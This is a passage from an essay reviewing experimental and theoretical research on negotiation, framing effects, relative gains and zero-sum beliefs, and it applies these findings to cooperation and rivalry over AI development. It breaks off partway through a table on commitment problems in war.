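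There is less experimental evidence on breakdowns. *Negotiation Impasses* (Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla, 2021) describes them as frequent and potentially costly. In a 1976 experiment by Yukl and colleagues, negotiators who could make offers on only one issue at a time had more breakdowns or lower joint gains than those who could offer only packages. But negotiators who miss the best deal often still agree to a worse one. Across 21,271 negotiations, Warsitzka and colleagues found that joint gains fell as the number of issues grew, but they found no relationship between the number of issues and the rate of breakdown.

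Hostility can also make negotiators more likely to overlook shared gains. In research that Bazerman and Chugh review in *Bounded Awareness*, angry negotiators judged their opponents' interests less accurately and reached lower joint gains. Hostility may also lead people to reject the claim that a deal benefits both sides. In a 1990 study that Bazerman describes, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans to assess an arms reduction proposal. They told one group, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and told another that it came from President Ronald Reagan. 44% of the Gorbachev group thought it favoured the United States or both sides equally, compared with 72% of the Reagan group. An American audience might similarly discount a Chinese official's description of an AI agreement as mutually beneficial, even if the description were accurate.

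Larger gains also don't reliably make people more satisfied. The Program on Negotiation's *When More is Less* reports that Charles Naquin found people significantly more satisfied after negotiating four issues than after negotiating a longer list, although the longer list offered more to trade. Henke found that when negotiators used a technique for identifying their objectives, their counterparts were more satisfied, but he found no such effect on the economic results.

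Accurate information can even cause resentment. Jill is happy because she thinks she got three quarters of the available gain. If she learns that the buyer would have paid $2,700, she will know that he got the better of her. The Program on Negotiation suggests that long-term relationships may thrive when both sides believe they did very well, though at least one of them must then be mistaken.

### How AI disputes differ from the experiments

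Experimenters build the shared gains into the task, so when a participant in the two-issue negotiation says that the other side's interests are directly opposed, they can see from the payoff table that this is wrong. Nobody has such a table for AI. A government that sees its interests as opposed to a rival's may have the fixed-pie bias, or it may be right about the issue in question. If it is right, compromise is the best that both can do, according to *Resolving Conflicts Between People and Over Time in the Transformation Toward Sustainability*, and searching for a trade wastes time.

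Participants also know what each outcome is worth to them, and they receive it if they agree. An AI company may not know how much a six-month delay would hurt it, because that depends on what its competitors and its own researchers discover in the meantime. A government can also break a promise to limit its AI programme once it has received what it wanted in return, whereas participants can't take back what they conceded after the experiment ends.

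The type of disagreement may matter too. *The impact of conflict issues on fixed-pie perceptions* (2000) compared negotiations about interests, factual questions and values, and found stronger fixed-pie beliefs in those about interests. Most of the experiments on trading concern interests such as price, pay and delivery dates. Some objections to AI are also about interests, such as a resident's electricity bill, but others are about whether people should build certain systems at all. Someone who objects to a system being built at all may have no other issue on which a concession would be worth more to them.

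The participants are typically individuals, often students, with small sums at stake. Researchers have broadened their samples, as Yao and colleagues did with managers, but the instructions can still rule out motives that matter outside the laboratory. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) reports a January 2026 experiment in which pairs of American adults negotiated a geography teacher's sale of a web domain to a small business owner. To make integrative deals possible, the researchers told participants that they were not competing with the other side for the bonus and should focus only on their own benefits. AI companies that want the same customers, and states that want military superiority, are by contrast competing with each other.

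## Does giving a dispute a cooperative label change behaviour?

Rivals may know exactly how much they could both gain and still fail to cooperate. The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. *Prisoner's dilemma*, a web page from the University of British Columbia, describes a classroom version with these points (A's come first):

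| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A earns more by defecting whatever B does, getting 5 instead of 3 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true of B. If both reason this way, each gets 1 when each could have had 3. This can happen even if neither has the fixed-pie bias, since both can see the payoffs in the table. But about 54% of the 28 players in the classroom version cooperated, so many of them probably cared about more than their own points.

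An experimenter can give this game a friendly or hostile name without changing any numbers in the table, which makes it a clean test of framing.

### The Wall Street Game and the Community Game

In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) told some players they were playing the "Wall Street Game" and others the "Community Game", in one experiment with American college students and another with Israeli pilots and their instructors. Players cooperated more under the Community label, both in the first round and overall. Bernold and colleagues (2023), in *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, list the gap as 34.6 percentage points among 48 players over seven rounds.

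Liberman and colleagues also asked people to predict behaviour in the game from the players' reputations. Those making the predictions greatly underestimated the effect of the label and could not tell who would cooperate and who would defect. The sample was small, but two words produced a strikingly large difference in behaviour.

### How a name could change a choice

A label might make players want to cooperate more. It might instead make them expect more cooperation from the other player, but this wouldn't matter here, because in the table each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does.

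It can if players dislike exploiting someone who has cooperated. Suppose this dislike is worth *g* points, so that defecting against a cooperator feels like getting 5 − *g*. Let *p* be the chance, in a player's estimation, that the other will cooperate. Cooperating is then worth 3*p*, and defecting is worth (5 − *g*)*p* + (1 − *p*). If *g* is more than 1, cooperating is better when

*p* > 1/(*g* − 1).

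With *g* = 3, a player should cooperate if she thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Two such players can settle into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and each is stable once both expect it. A label that raises each player's estimate from 40% to 60% will switch both from defecting to cooperating without changing what either wants. A player with *g* = 0 will defect at any value of *p*.

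In 2012, the economist Tore Ellingsen and colleagues published an experiment that separates the two explanations. They described a prisoner's dilemma neutrally except for its name, which was either the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game". When both players chose at the same time, they cooperated more if it was called the Community Game. Bernold and colleagues list the gap as 18.5 percentage points, with 448 participants.

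Ellingsen and colleagues then changed who decided and when. In one version, only one of the two players chose her own action. She had no need to predict the other player's choice, so the label could affect her only by changing what she wanted. In this version, behaviour no longer differed between the labels.

The label's effect also disappeared when the players moved one after the other. The second player sees the first player's move, so she faces no strategic uncertainty, as Ghidoni and Suetens point out in *Empirical Evidence on Repeated Sequential Games*. If she has *g* = 3, she will match whatever she sees. The first player still has to predict her reply, which depends on what she wants. If the label doesn't change what she wants, it gives the first player no reason to expect a different reply. When both players choose at once, each player's choice depends partly on what she thinks the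 other expects her to do, and a label that both have heard can shift these expectations together.

Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that labels work as coordination devices, which help people settle on one of several stable outcomes, and that labels affect people's beliefs rather than their preferences. The average effect may hide large differences between people. In *Gender differences in social framing effects*, Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues (2013) found that women were highly sensitive to the label in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and men were not.

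Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, doubt that the result for sequential play rules out a change in preferences. They speculate that taking turns may remind people less of working together, so the word "community" may not bring cooperation to mind as strongly. They also note that people who say they expect cooperation may be basing that expectation on their own decision to cooperate, so a correlation between beliefs and behaviour can't show which came first.

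### When only one person decides

Dictator games offer another test. One person, the dictator, divides some money, and the other has no say. The dictator doesn't have to predict what the other person will do, so a label can affect the division only through what the dictator wants. In *Do People Care about Social Context?* (2011), Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues found that dictators' behaviour was insensitive to social labels.

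Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2019) compared the two games directly in *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player held 100 units. Some players chose how much to pass to the other player, and the experimenters doubled that amount. Others chose how much to take from the other player, and the experimenters doubled what they left. Both versions allowed the same final payoffs, but average cooperation was more than twice as high when players were passing money. Players also expected more cooperation in that version. In the dictator games, the same change of wording made no significant difference.

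Wording can, however, affect generosity even when dictators have nobody's behaviour to predict. Flage (2025), in *Taking games*, combined 39 experiments and found that dictators left recipients about 35.5% of the money when they were taking it and 27.5% when they were giving it. Goerg and colleagues had only 48 dictators for each wording, probably too few to detect a difference of that size. But telling a dictator that the money starts in someone else's account suggests that it belongs to that person, which a name like "Community Game" does not, so Flage's result is stronger evidence about ownership and taking than about cooperative labels.

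### Weaker and contrary results

Bernold and colleagues tested labels on 188 people in Zürich, using a game for groups of four. Each player received 20 points and chose how many to put in a common pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.4 points to the player who gave it and 1.6 to the group as a whole. Each player would finish with 32 points if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if no one contributed.

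In a single round, the label made no significant difference. Players gave an average of 11.2 points in the Community Game and 11.5 in the Wall Street Game, and expected similar amounts from others. They then played ten more rounds with changing partners, seeing the results after each one. Over those ten rounds, contributions averaged 11.2 points in the Community Game and 7.4 in the Wall Street Game, where they fell from 10.5 in the first of these rounds to 4.6 in the last.

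Most of the benefit came from people whom an earlier test had classed as prosocial because they put substantial weight on other people's payoffs. These players gave 76% of their points in the first round of the Community Game and 67% in the last, compared with 49% and 28% in the Wall Street Game. Bernold and colleagues suggest that the Community label encouraged people who were already prosocial to act on their preferences, whatever others did. This explanation differs from Ellingsen's because it gives preferences more influence under one label than the other. But each label had only two sessions, and the players in a session kept meeting one another, so a few people who gave little early on could have led many others to give less.

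Eriksson and Strimling also found modest effects in a four-person game. When participants made hypothetical decisions about 100 units, they gave 57 in "The Teamwork Game" and 41 in "The Paying Taxes Game". With a chance of real payment, they gave 59 and 50, and the difference was not quite statistically significant. In the paid study's unlabelled versions, more than three quarters of participants said the game reminded them of teamwork, and these participants gave more than the others. A cooperative label can add little for people who already see the situation as cooperative.

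It's also unclear whether cooperative labels increase cooperation or competitive ones reduce it. In a 2014 experiment by Christoph Engel and David Rand, which Goerg and colleagues summarise, people playing a neutrally described prisoner's dilemma behaved like those who saw a cooperative description. This suggests that dropping competitive language matters more than adding cooperative language. But in the repeated game in Zürich, players given a neutral label gave 8.3 points on average, much closer to the Wall Street group than to the Community group.

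The same word can also have opposite effects in different countries, so a slogan that reassures people in one may not reassure people in another. Eriksson and Strimling describe an experiment in which calling a game a "community experiment" raised contributions in Switzerland and lowered them in Germany. The researchers who ran it attributed this to the German word *Gemeinschaft*, which has positive associations in Switzerland and negative ones in Germany.

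More surprisingly, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports that average contributions in a repeated game, in which players moved one after another, were significantly higher under the name "Wall Street" than under "Community". The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for what players expected of others and what they thought others expected of them. This supports the view that labels work through beliefs, though the same objection about correlation applies. It also shows that a label can affect sequential play, perhaps because repetition leaves players uncertain about later rounds. Evidently, a cooperative-sounding name won't necessarily make people expect cooperation.

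### Gains and losses in negotiation

Negotiation researchers have separately studied how people respond to an offer when they think of it as a gain or as a loss. In the earlier example, A's 55 is a gain of 5 over the 50 it holds today, but a loss of 20 compared with the 75 it asked for. *Negotiating Rationally* (Neale and Bazerman, 1992) explains why the comparison A uses could affect whether it accepts. People tend to prefer a certain gain to a gamble of equal expected value, but prefer the gamble when the choice is between losses. Settling is relatively certain and holding out for more is a gamble, so A could be more likely to settle if it compares the offer with 50 than with 75.

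In one hypothetical example, a manager can either save one of three plants and 2,000 of 6,000 jobs for certain, or take a one-in-three chance of saving all the plants and jobs. About 76% of managers chose the certain option when the outcomes were described as jobs saved, but only 22% chose it when the same outcomes were described as jobs lost.

In one experiment, Neale and Bazerman had participants negotiate a labour contract covering five issues. They told half of them that any concession from their opening offer would be a loss to the people they represented, and the other half that any improvement on the current contract would be a gain. Participants who thought in terms of losses conceded less and reached fewer agreements than those who thought in terms of gains, who also considered the outcomes fairer.

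Framing that leads to more agreements can also reduce the profit from each one, as another experiment found. Researchers told some participants in a market to maximise net profit and others to minimise expenses. These goals were equivalent, since cutting expenses from $2,000 to $1,500 on an $8,000 sale raises net profit from $6,000 to $6,500. But those told to maximise profit conceded more and completed significantly more deals. They earned more in total, although they made less on each deal.

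De Dreu and colleagues (1994), in *Effects of gain-loss frames in negotiation*, studied 107 undergraduates and found that negotiators demanded less and conceded more when their opponent communicated in terms of gains instead of losses. The effect was stronger among negotiators who were themselves thinking about gains.

These results are stronger evidence than the label experiments that talking about gains leads to agreement. But the gain wording also makes people concede more. Neale and Bazerman advise negotiators to win concessions by stressing what the other side could gain, and to resist the same argument when the other side makes it. A weaker party might therefore suspect that a powerful company is talking about shared gains to get them to settle for less.

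Neale and Bazerman warn that a comparison that makes an offer look like a gain to one party often makes it look like a loss to the other, so they suggest that a mediator meet each party separately and give each a different comparison. This is hard to do in a public speech.

### Where a cooperative label could help

Suppose two AI companies are racing because each expects the other to race, though each would slow down to let safety measures keep up if the other did the same. In some models of AI competition, both racing and mutual restraint are stable. If both companies hear AI described as a shared project, and each thinks the other takes the description seriously, both may come to expect restraint and slow down. This is an inference from the coordination account, since the players' choices in these experiments involved points and small sums of money.

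If racing benefits a company whatever its rival does, a cooperative label should do little and could backfire. In the table at the start of this section, a player who cares only about points expects to gain 1 + *p* more by defecting than by cooperating. Convincing that player that the other will probably cooperate makes defecting more attractive.

A label should also matter less if one side can watch the other move first. A player with *g* = 3 who sees her rival cooperate will cooperate too, whatever the game is called. A rival who knows this should cooperate, because he would get 3 points instead of the 1 he would get by defecting. Inspections that let each side check the other's conduct might therefore produce the cooperation that a label is meant to encourage, without either side having to guess what the other will do.

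The players in the experiments also heard the game's name from an experimenter with no stake in the result. Companies and governments hear from their rivals that both sides can gain, and may discount the claim, as the Americans in Ross and Stillinger's study discounted Gorbachev's proposal.

The stakes also differ. The participants in Zürich earned an average of 34 Swiss francs, plus 10 for showing up. A government that holds back while its rival builds a decisive weapon could lose far more. If a player with *g* = 3 would lose 20 points by cooperating with a defector, instead of getting 0, she should cooperate only if she is more than 95% sure that the other player will. A label that raises her estimate from 40% to 60% would not change her choice.

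## Do people accept a gain when a rival gains more?

In the earlier 55/95 outcome, A gains 5 and B gains 45. A speaker can truthfully tell A that both sides gain. A may believe this and still refuse because it cares about relative gains, meaning how much it gains compared with B.

### When a rival's larger gain matters

Scholars of international relations debated relative gains in the late 1980s and early 1990s. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states have no world government to protect them, so each must worry that a partner who gains more today will be a stronger enemy later. If V is a state's own payoff and W is its partner's, he wrote, the state values an agreement at

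V − k(W − V)

where k is how much the state minds each unit of the gap. A state with k = 0 cares only about its own payoff. Grieco expected k to be larger towards an old adversary than towards an ally, larger for a state in decline, and larger where a state can easily convert its gains into power.

A has 50 today, so the 55/95 outcome gives A a gain of 5 but leaves it 40 behind B. If A minds each unit of B's lead k times as much as it values a unit of its own, the outcome is worth 5 − 40k to A, and A will refuse it if k is above 0.125. A will accept 75/75 whatever its k, because it gains 25 and there is no gap.

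Abundance doesn't necessarily make people more willing to accept a rival's larger gain. Suppose, as in Drexler's argument, that two parties start with 0.5 each, the total grows to 1,000, and A gets 100 of it. A gains 99.5 and B gains 899.5, so A will refuse if k is above 99.5/800, or about 0.124. A is now 200 times as rich as before, but this limit is almost the same as when A became only 10% richer. If A measures both sides' gains in logarithmic utility, the limit rises from about 0.17 in the 10% case to 2.4 here, and A becomes much easier to satisfy. But a government that fears B's army has reason to compare resources instead of utility, because resources buy weapons.

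Robert Powell argued in 1991 that states needn't care about relative gains for their own sake. In his model, each state wants only to be better off itself, but a state that gains more may later use force to take what the other has. If fighting would leave the attacker worse off, neither has to fear the other's larger gain, and they can cooperate. Trade patterns offer some support for this view. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield found that countries traded more freely with their military allies than with other countries.

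Duncan Snidal pointed out, also in 1991, that the importance of relative gains depends on the number of states. If A and B are the only two, a deal that gives A 5 and B 45 leaves A 40 further behind B. If there are also nine states that gain nothing, the ten states other than A gain an average of 4.5, slightly less than A does. A may also lose more by refusing, because B can offer the deal to another state. Relative gains should therefore matter most when two powers far outweigh all others.

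### Trade with a rival

Experiments on trade have tested whether ordinary people also care about relative gains. In August 2018, during the US-China trade war, researchers surveyed 1,733 Americans. Some read that the United States proposed to remove limits on imports, which would benefit citizens of both countries. Others read that it proposed to impose limits, which would benefit Americans and hurt people in the other country. The other country was either China or an unnamed "Country X". Some respondents in each group also read a statement comparing the two countries' gains or losses. All respondents then rated their support for the policy from 0 to 6.

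| Policy | Extra statement | Change in support: China | Change in support: Country X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits (both gain) | The partner's citizens gain much more than Americans | −0.71 | −0.29 |
| Impose limits (Americans gain, partner loses) | The partner's citizens lose much more than Americans gain | −0.57 | −0.80 |

When both sides gained, Americans liked the policy less if they learned that China would gain more. Their support fell by 0.71 when the partner was China and by 0.29 when it was Country X, and the second drop was not quite statistically significant. The larger drop for China could reflect rivalry, but a rough calculation from the published significance levels suggests that the difference could also be due to chance. Some respondents may have thought an unequal split unfair, whoever the partner was. The experiment didn't include a policy under which Americans gained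 more, so it is better evidence that people dislike falling behind than that they want to be ahead.

Support fell when the other side stood to lose more, even when the other side was China, so respondents did not care only about their lead. When they read that China's losses would exceed America's gains, the share who gave written reasons such as not wanting others to suffer rose by 16 percentage points. Concern for the other side's citizens seems to have outweighed any wish to be ahead. Respondents may also have objected to a policy that would leave the two countries worse off in total, although few gave this reason.

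This sympathy may explain an earlier result that seemed to show indifference. In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) asked 2,350 Americans to rate their support, on a four-point scale, for policies that changed the number of jobs at home and abroad. When the United States gained jobs, average support was almost the same whether its partner also gained jobs (2.74) or lost them (2.78). Some people may have disliked seeing the partner catch up while others disliked seeing it suffer, so that the two reactions cancelled out.

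The averages combined opposite reactions. Mutz and Kim had measured respondents' social dominance orientation, a preference for hierarchy between groups, two to three months earlier. People below the median preferred the policy that benefited both countries, while those above it preferred the policy that hurt the partner, even though American gains were the same under both. The half of respondents who had said that trade creates jobs in other countries and destroys them in the United States also preferred the policy that hurt the partner. Only 11% had said that trade creates jobs in both.

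In *How Much is One American Worth?*, Mutz and Lee compared these Americans with 2,000 Canadians who read the same descriptions in 2016. Canadians preferred the policy that created jobs in both countries to the one that created jobs only in Canada. Only 27% of Canadians saw trade as a contest for jobs, compared with about 50% of Americans. Americans who saw it that way supported the policy that benefited both countries slightly less than the one that benefited only the United States. But Canadians preferred mutual gains even if they had said that trade costs Canada jobs, so believing that trade is usually zero-sum doesn't always stop people from welcoming a deal that benefits both sides.

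The same experiment asked people to weigh jobs at home against jobs abroad. According to Ramanathan, who summarised the results for the American Political Science Association, about ten jobs gained abroad were enough to make up for one lost in Canada. Americans would rather gain one job and have foreigners lose 1,000 than lose one job and have foreigners gain 1,000. A larger global total is a weak argument for people with these priorities unless they clearly get part of it.

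Mutz and Lee attribute the national difference to Americans' greater enthusiasm for competition. The two countries also differ in size and dependence on trade, so the comparison can't establish the cause. Results within each country give the explanation more support. In both, people with a high social dominance orientation were more supportive than others of the policy that hurt the partner, and people with high empathy were less supportive.

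Grieco expected states in decline to be more sensitive to relative gains. *Power Transitions and International Economic Cooperation* (Nguyen, Sattler and Schweinberger, 2022) reports the same pattern among citizens. The researchers surveyed 1,900 Americans and 2,494 Chinese about a proposed trade agreement, and some respondents first saw a forecast that their country's economy would rise or decline relative to the partner's. On a scale from −2 to 2, Americans' average support was 0.7 without a forecast, 0.4 when the forecast was that an unnamed partner would overtake the United States, and 0.1 when that partner was China. A forecast that the United States would extend its lead did not raise support.

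Chinese respondents reacted less strongly to a forecast of decline, with support falling from 0.8 to 0.7. Their support was lowest when they read that China would overtake the United States, even though this meant China's relative position would improve. Seeing the United States named may have been enough to lower their support. Similar hostility toward a rival probably explains part of the American result for China, because every group that read about an agreement with China also saw the forecast.

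### Equality mistaken for a loss

In the 2018 survey, the researchers told respondents that Americans would gain from the trade policy. In other studies, people have misjudged whether they gain at all. *If you rise, I fall* (Brown, Jacoby-Senghor and Raymundo, 2022) reports nine studies with 4,197 participants. Most of the studies asked members of better-off groups about policies to help worse-off ones. In the first, white Americans read that banks would lend $7.3 billion more to Latino homebuyers without changing lending to white homebuyers, or read about similar policies on jobs, pay and university places. They then rated the effect on their own group from −3 (greatly harm) to +3 (greatly improve).

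The correct answer was 0, and the average answer was −0.50. Participants who read about a policy that took resources from the worse-off group, again without changing their own group's resources, gave an average of +0.47. On average, participants treated a smaller lead as a loss and a larger lead as a gain. When a policy closed a gap between two groups of white people, participants saw no significant harm to the group that was ahead.

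Brown and colleagues then tried several reassurances. Telling participants that a policy would eventually increase resources for everyone left the average at −0.33. Telling them that there were far more than enough resources to carry out the policy made no significant difference. This assurance resembles the promise of abundance from AI, so its failure is a reason to doubt that such a promise will calm distributive conflict.

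A more specific guarantee seemed to work better. When participants read that anyone in their group who wanted the resource could have it, for instance that every applicant would get a mortgage, the average was −0.12. Participants who correctly recalled the details still averaged −0.18. This compares different studies, but it suggests that people find a guarantee about their own access more reassuring than a statement about the total.

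Some participants may have doubted that a bank would really lend more to one group without lending less to another. To reduce this problem, Brown and colleagues invented two teams, the Rattlers and the Eagles. They assigned 496 people to the Rattlers, who had received 126 bonuses in earlier weeks, compared with 79 for the Eagles. Half considered a proposal to add 5 bonuses for the Rattlers and 50 for the Eagles, making the totals 131 and 129. The other half considered a proposal to remove the same numbers, leaving 121 and 29. Participants knew that their votes would decide how many bonuses the researchers paid.

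On the same scale, participants rated the first proposal's effect on their chances of a bonus at −1.00 and the second's at +0.71, so on average they got the direction wrong both times. About 46% voted for the proposal that benefited both teams and 42% for the one that hurt both, which is not a significant difference. The teams had no history and no reason to fear each other, so neither old prejudice nor concern for security can explain this result.

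Six earlier experiments on university admissions found that labels can add to the mistake. Members of the majority considered policies that would admit more applicants from underrepresented minorities and more from everyone else. When the researchers called these "diversity" policies, majority members thought they would harm their own group. When the researchers called them "leadership" policies, majority members saw the benefit if their own group gained more, but not if minority applicants did. Participants whom the researchers placed in the minority, both Black and white, judged the diversity policies accurately, so the error seems to come from belonging to the group that is ahead rather than from being white.

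### Why each side believes its own promise

*The psychology of asymmetric zero-sum beliefs* (Roberts and Davidai, 2022) reports seven studies showing that people tend to believe that others gain at their expense but not that they gain at others' expense. Americans, for example, believe that the United States loses when China gains, but that the whole world, including China, gains when the United States does. Republicans and Democrats hold similar beliefs about each other. The asymmetry disappears when people judge relations that don't involve them or their group.

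This helps explain why a sincere promise of shared gains may fail. An American official may believe that American leadership in AI will benefit everyone, and a Chinese official may believe the same of Chinese leadership. Each can honestly describe their own country's success as positive-sum and the other's as a threat, but neither reassures the other country, which they most need to persuade. Outsiders may judge such claims more impartially, which is a reason to have a third country or an independent body assess who would gain.

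Roberts and Davidai also found that people held these beliefs more strongly when they felt threatened by the other side's success. Reassuring people about their own side's strengths removed the asymmetry. Davidai and Tepper (2023) explain in *The psychology of zero-sum beliefs* that, with China, this meant affirming America's advantage. It is hard to reassure two rivals this way at once, because a speaker can't truthfully tell both that they are ahead. It could work if each leads in the area it cares about most.

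### A mistake or a preference?

If A rejects 55/95 because it thinks it will end up below 50, accurate figures may change its mind. If it fears that B will use the extra wealth against it, the figures give it more reason to worry, and it needs protection from B instead. If it understands the offer and still prefers 50/50 to trailing by 40, there is no error to correct, and A would accept only if it got a larger share or decided that the gap matters less than it thought.

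Brown and colleagues' results on the two teams look mainly like error, because participants misjudged their own chances of a bonus. The more harm they saw in a proposal, the less likely they were to vote for it. The 2018 trade result looks more like preference, since respondents had just read that Americans would gain, but liked the policy less when they learned that China would gain more. Even there, some may have worried about what China would do with its gains.

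Preference and error can also reinforce each other. When Mutz and Kim checked how respondents had understood the policies, people thought the United States gained more when its partner lost jobs than when its partner gained them, though the American gain was identical. Knowing that a rival has gained can make one's own gain look smaller. Repeating that both sides win may therefore make the audience feel worse off by drawing attention to the rival's gain.

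People may change their decision without correcting the error. In their last study, Brown and colleagues described a proposal that gave the Eagles 50 more bonuses and took none from the Rattlers. Among Rattlers, 66% voted for it when they considered it alone, and 87% did when they saw it beside a proposal that also made the teams more equal but took 50 bonuses from the Rattlers. Seeing the alternative did not significantly weaken their mistaken belief that the first proposal would slightly reduce their own chances of a bonus. They may have chosen what they saw as the lesser harm. Such votes would settle a dispute for a while but leave people feeling that they had lost.

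Researchers can also be too quick to call a belief mistaken. Brown and colleagues surveyed 821 white and Asian voters in California about Proposition 16, a 2020 measure to allow affirmative action in public universities and employment. Voters who expected it to harm their group were more likely to oppose it, even after allowing for their political views. But Brown and colleagues did not call that expectation a misperception, because they couldn't say how the measure would have affected these groups.

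### What weakens zero-sum beliefs

Davidai and Tepper trace zero-sum beliefs to feelings of threat, a sense that resources are scarce, and too little thought about indirect effects. In several experiments, prompting people to think further reduced these beliefs. People were less likely to see a sale as benefiting only the seller when they considered that buyers and sellers want different things, and less likely to see profits as harmful to society when they considered how companies and customers respond to each other over time. In a working paper on trade, people's zero-sum beliefs weakened after they thought about how money spent on imports returns as investment.

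In each case, participants considered how a benefit might reach the other party. An AI company could similarly explain who would receive cheaper medical care and how, instead of repeating that everyone will benefit. This would also make it easier to tell if the benefit isn't going to arrive.

*Zero-Sum Views and Support for Redistribution Across Borders* (Balietti and Marino-Fages, 2026) tests positive-sum framing more directly, in an experiment with 2,116 British adults. Some participants recalled a time when one person's success required another's failure, while others recalled a time when several people succeeded without hurting each other. Each group then worked through short scenarios that reinforced the idea behind its memories. The zero-sum group scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a scale of zero-sum beliefs, a fairly small difference, and was less likely to give part of a £1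 bonus to a charity fighting poverty abroad.

Stated views on trade, migration and international aid moved in the same direction, but the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers measured everything in one sitting, so we don't know how long the effect lasts. They also had no neutral group, so the zero-sum exercise may account for the whole difference. Telling participants where their household ranked in the world's income distribution, which most had underestimated, offset the effect on donations.

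People with zero-sum beliefs aren't always less willing to share. The American Economic Association describes a US survey by Chinoy and colleagues (2026) in which people with a more zero-sum outlook were more likely to support government redistribution and affirmative action, as well as tighter limits on immigration. Someone who thinks the rich gain at the expense of the poor has a reason to want higher taxes on the rich. Persuading them that AI is positive-sum could weaken their support for policies that would spread its gains. But we can't infer from such a correlation what would happen if beliefs changed. Balietti and Marino-Fages found a similar correlation between zero-sum views and stated support for global redistribution among their own participants, yet the zero-sum exercise reduced donations.

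Zero-sum beliefs may depend more on how gains are divided than on how speakers describe them. Davidai (2023) found that the wider people perceive the gap between rich and poor to be, the more they see success as zero-sum. If AI makes a few people enormously rich, the public may become less willing to believe that everyone can gain, even if average incomes rise.

*Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) reports 12 studies with 2,615 participants, in which people consistently overestimated how zero-sum others' beliefs were. If rival governments make the same mistake, each may prepare for a more hostile opponent than it faces. Correcting the mistake could lead both to expect more cooperation, as a shared label can in a coordination game, even if neither comes to care less about its relative position.

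### From trade and bonuses to AI

These experiments show that a true statement about mutual gain can fail to persuade people. They don't measure how often this happens with AI, because the researchers again set the payoffs themselves. A worker who expects to lose from AI may be making the Rattlers' mistake or may be right.

People may resist sharing AI's benefits with a rival more than the trade results suggest. Grieco and Powell both expected relative gains to matter more when a state can turn them into military power, and an advanced AI system may help design weapons or attack computer networks. The 2018 survey asked about the welfare of ordinary citizens, which probably encouraged sympathy. The researchers suggested that people might answer differently if the question described gains to countries. Respondents who didn't want Chinese families to suffer might still want the Chinese government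 to have weaker AI.

But the trade results may overstate the resistance to some agreements on AI. If two governments share information that prevents an accident that would have hurt both about equally, they benefit about equally. The gap in gains in Grieco's formula is then close to zero, so even a very suspicious state should accept. The same governments might refuse to share computer chips or advanced models, because one could gain far more than the other.

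The participants were also members of the public, not the officials and executives who decide what to build. Public opinion can limit what a government can sign, but leaders have better information about their rivals and often more to lose personally if they fall behind. The experiments are most useful for predicting how voters might react to an agreement with a rival. They suggest that negotiators should expect the public to ask how much the other side is getting, and should prepare a better answer than that everyone benefits.

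## Why do disputes persist when a deal would benefit everyone?

Two rivals can understand all the possible gains from a deal, care only about their own share, and still end up in a ruinous fight. War, the extreme case, kills people and destroys property, so both sides would have done better to agree on the eventual outcome without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from reaching that agreement beforehand.

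In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both do better with any split from $31/$69 to $69/$31. A stronger state can demand more, but both sides still prefer a range of deals to war. If state A has an 80% chance of winning, war is worth $60 to A and nothing to state B, so both prefer any split that gives A between $60 and $100.

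Two states can both do better by making a deal than by fighting if there is a true probability that each would win, neither likes gambling for its own sake, and they can divide what they are disputing. Every dispute between such states is positive-sum compared with fighting, including the disputes that lead to war. The existence of a better deal therefore can't explain why some disputes end peacefully.

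Fearon considers three reasons why states may fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all. They may have reason to bluff about what they know, they may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement, or they may be unable to divide what they want. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that these conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so we can't use them to predict which disputes will turn violent.

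### Reasons to bluff

If each state is certain of victory, each values war at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy both. They could correct the mistake by sharing what they know about their armies. But a state has a reason to exaggerate its strength if doing so can win concessions.

Fearon shows how this can make talk worthless. Suppose A must decide how much to demand without knowing how willing B is to fight, and B can first say anything without penalty. If A demanded less after a tough statement, B would make that statement whether or not it was true. A therefore ignores it and demands what it would have demanded anyway, so the risk of war doesn't change.

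In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and such warnings had little effect on German leaders. In 1904, Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win a war with Japan, while Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50% chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims, and revealing the war plan would have made it less likely to work.

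Saying that both sides can gain is as easy for a weak side as for a strong one, so it doesn't reveal how strong either side is. States can make themselves more believable by doing something costly, such as mobilising troops, but this can bring war closer. Inspection is safer if it can establish the facts without exposing a side to attack, but that may be difficult when AI capabilities are hidden.

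Persuasion is more likely to help if leaders are simply wrong about their chances of winning. When a rival who might know something they don't stands firm, rational leaders should lower their estimate of those chances, but Fearon knew of no clear case in which leaders had done so. He suggests that faulty reasoning may cause more disagreements about strength than secret information does. But an overconfident leader needs to hear how the war is likely to go, which a general message about shared gains doesn't address.

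### Promises that a stronger party would break

In a commitment problem, a deal fails because one party will later have the power and the motive to break it. Suppose A and B are dividing a prize worth 100 a year for ten years. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 now and 0.9 from the second year onwards. The winner takes all that remains of the prize, and each side loses 10 by fighting.

| Course of events | A gets | B gets |
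|---|---|---|
| War now | 0.6 × 1,000 − 10 = 590 | 0.4 × 1,000 − 10 = 390 |
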